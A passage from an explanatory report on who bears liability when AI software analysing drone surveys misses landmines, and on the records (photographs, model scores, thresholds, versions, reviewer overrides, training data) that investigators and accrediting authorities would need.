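These rules make the approval of AI more important. If Lebanon's authority approved a drone survey and the operator carried it out as agreed, the operator would probably not be liable for a mine that the software missed. The question would then be why the authority had approved the software. An operator that used the software without approval would be in a much weaker position.

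The company that made the software may also share the liability. GICHD lists commercial suppliers of equipment and of services such as digital mapping among demining organisations, and in its example liability can fall on several parties. Contracts therefore need to specify what the supplier is responsible for.

### What records would an investigator need?

Suppose a mine injures someone three years after an authority released a field based on a drone survey. If the operator's report says only "AI survey completed, no mines found", an investigator could not tell what went wrong. With the original photographs, the software's scores and the reviewer's decisions, the investigator could check whether the mine was visible, how the software scored it and whether the reviewer dismissed it.

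| What the records show | What probably went wrong | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No clear photograph of the spot | The survey covered less ground than its map claimed | The survey team |
| A clear photograph of undisturbed soil | The mine was buried, so a camera was the wrong sensor | Whoever planned and approved the survey |
| A visible mine with a score below the threshold | The threshold was too high or the model did not recognise the mine | The operator and the developer |
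| An alarm that a reviewer cancelled | The reviewer mistook the mine for something harmless | The reviewer and the supervisor |

(If the mine arrived after the survey, in a flood for example, the photograph might also show undisturbed soil.)

The investigator would also need to know which version of the model the operator had used, and at what threshold. Perhaps the authority approved version 3 with a threshold of 0.2, and the operator later installed version 4 and raised the threshold to 0.5 to reduce alarms. If the missed mine had scored 0.3, raising the threshold without approval would have caused the miss. If it had scored 0.1, version 4 would have missed it at either threshold, though version 3 might have given it a different score. To check that, the investigator would need a saved copy of version 3.

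Operators should therefore keep the scores of objects that fell below the threshold as well as the alarms. They should also record who set the threshold and every case in which a person overruled the software by adding or removing an alarm. Software settings are a natural addition to the records organisations are already asked to keep. Under the 2019 text, they should record and analyse how well their equipment performs against different hazards, and GICHD asks for maps, team assignments and equipment logs that investigators can trace.

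Training data are harder to obtain. Gasser points out that two identical systems trained on different data are not the same thing, and that developers mostly keep their data secret. An operator could at least require a list of the mines, terrain and seasons in the training set, which would show whether it included the type of mine the model missed.

Gasser also warns that machine learning leaves no audit trail. This is partly true, because the records may show that a model gave a mine a score of 0.1 but not why. But they can still show more than a deminer's memory of a signal dismissed three years earlier. An authority can test the saved model on similar pictures to find out whether the miss was a one-off or part of a pattern.

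Operators may not keep such records unless they have to. At the Luxembourg conference, a supplier of commercial explosives explained that EU rules require a unique code on every unit and give national authorities full access to the stock lists. According to GICHD, this legal requirement drove the development of the tracking technology. A mine action authority could likewise require these records as a condition of accreditation.
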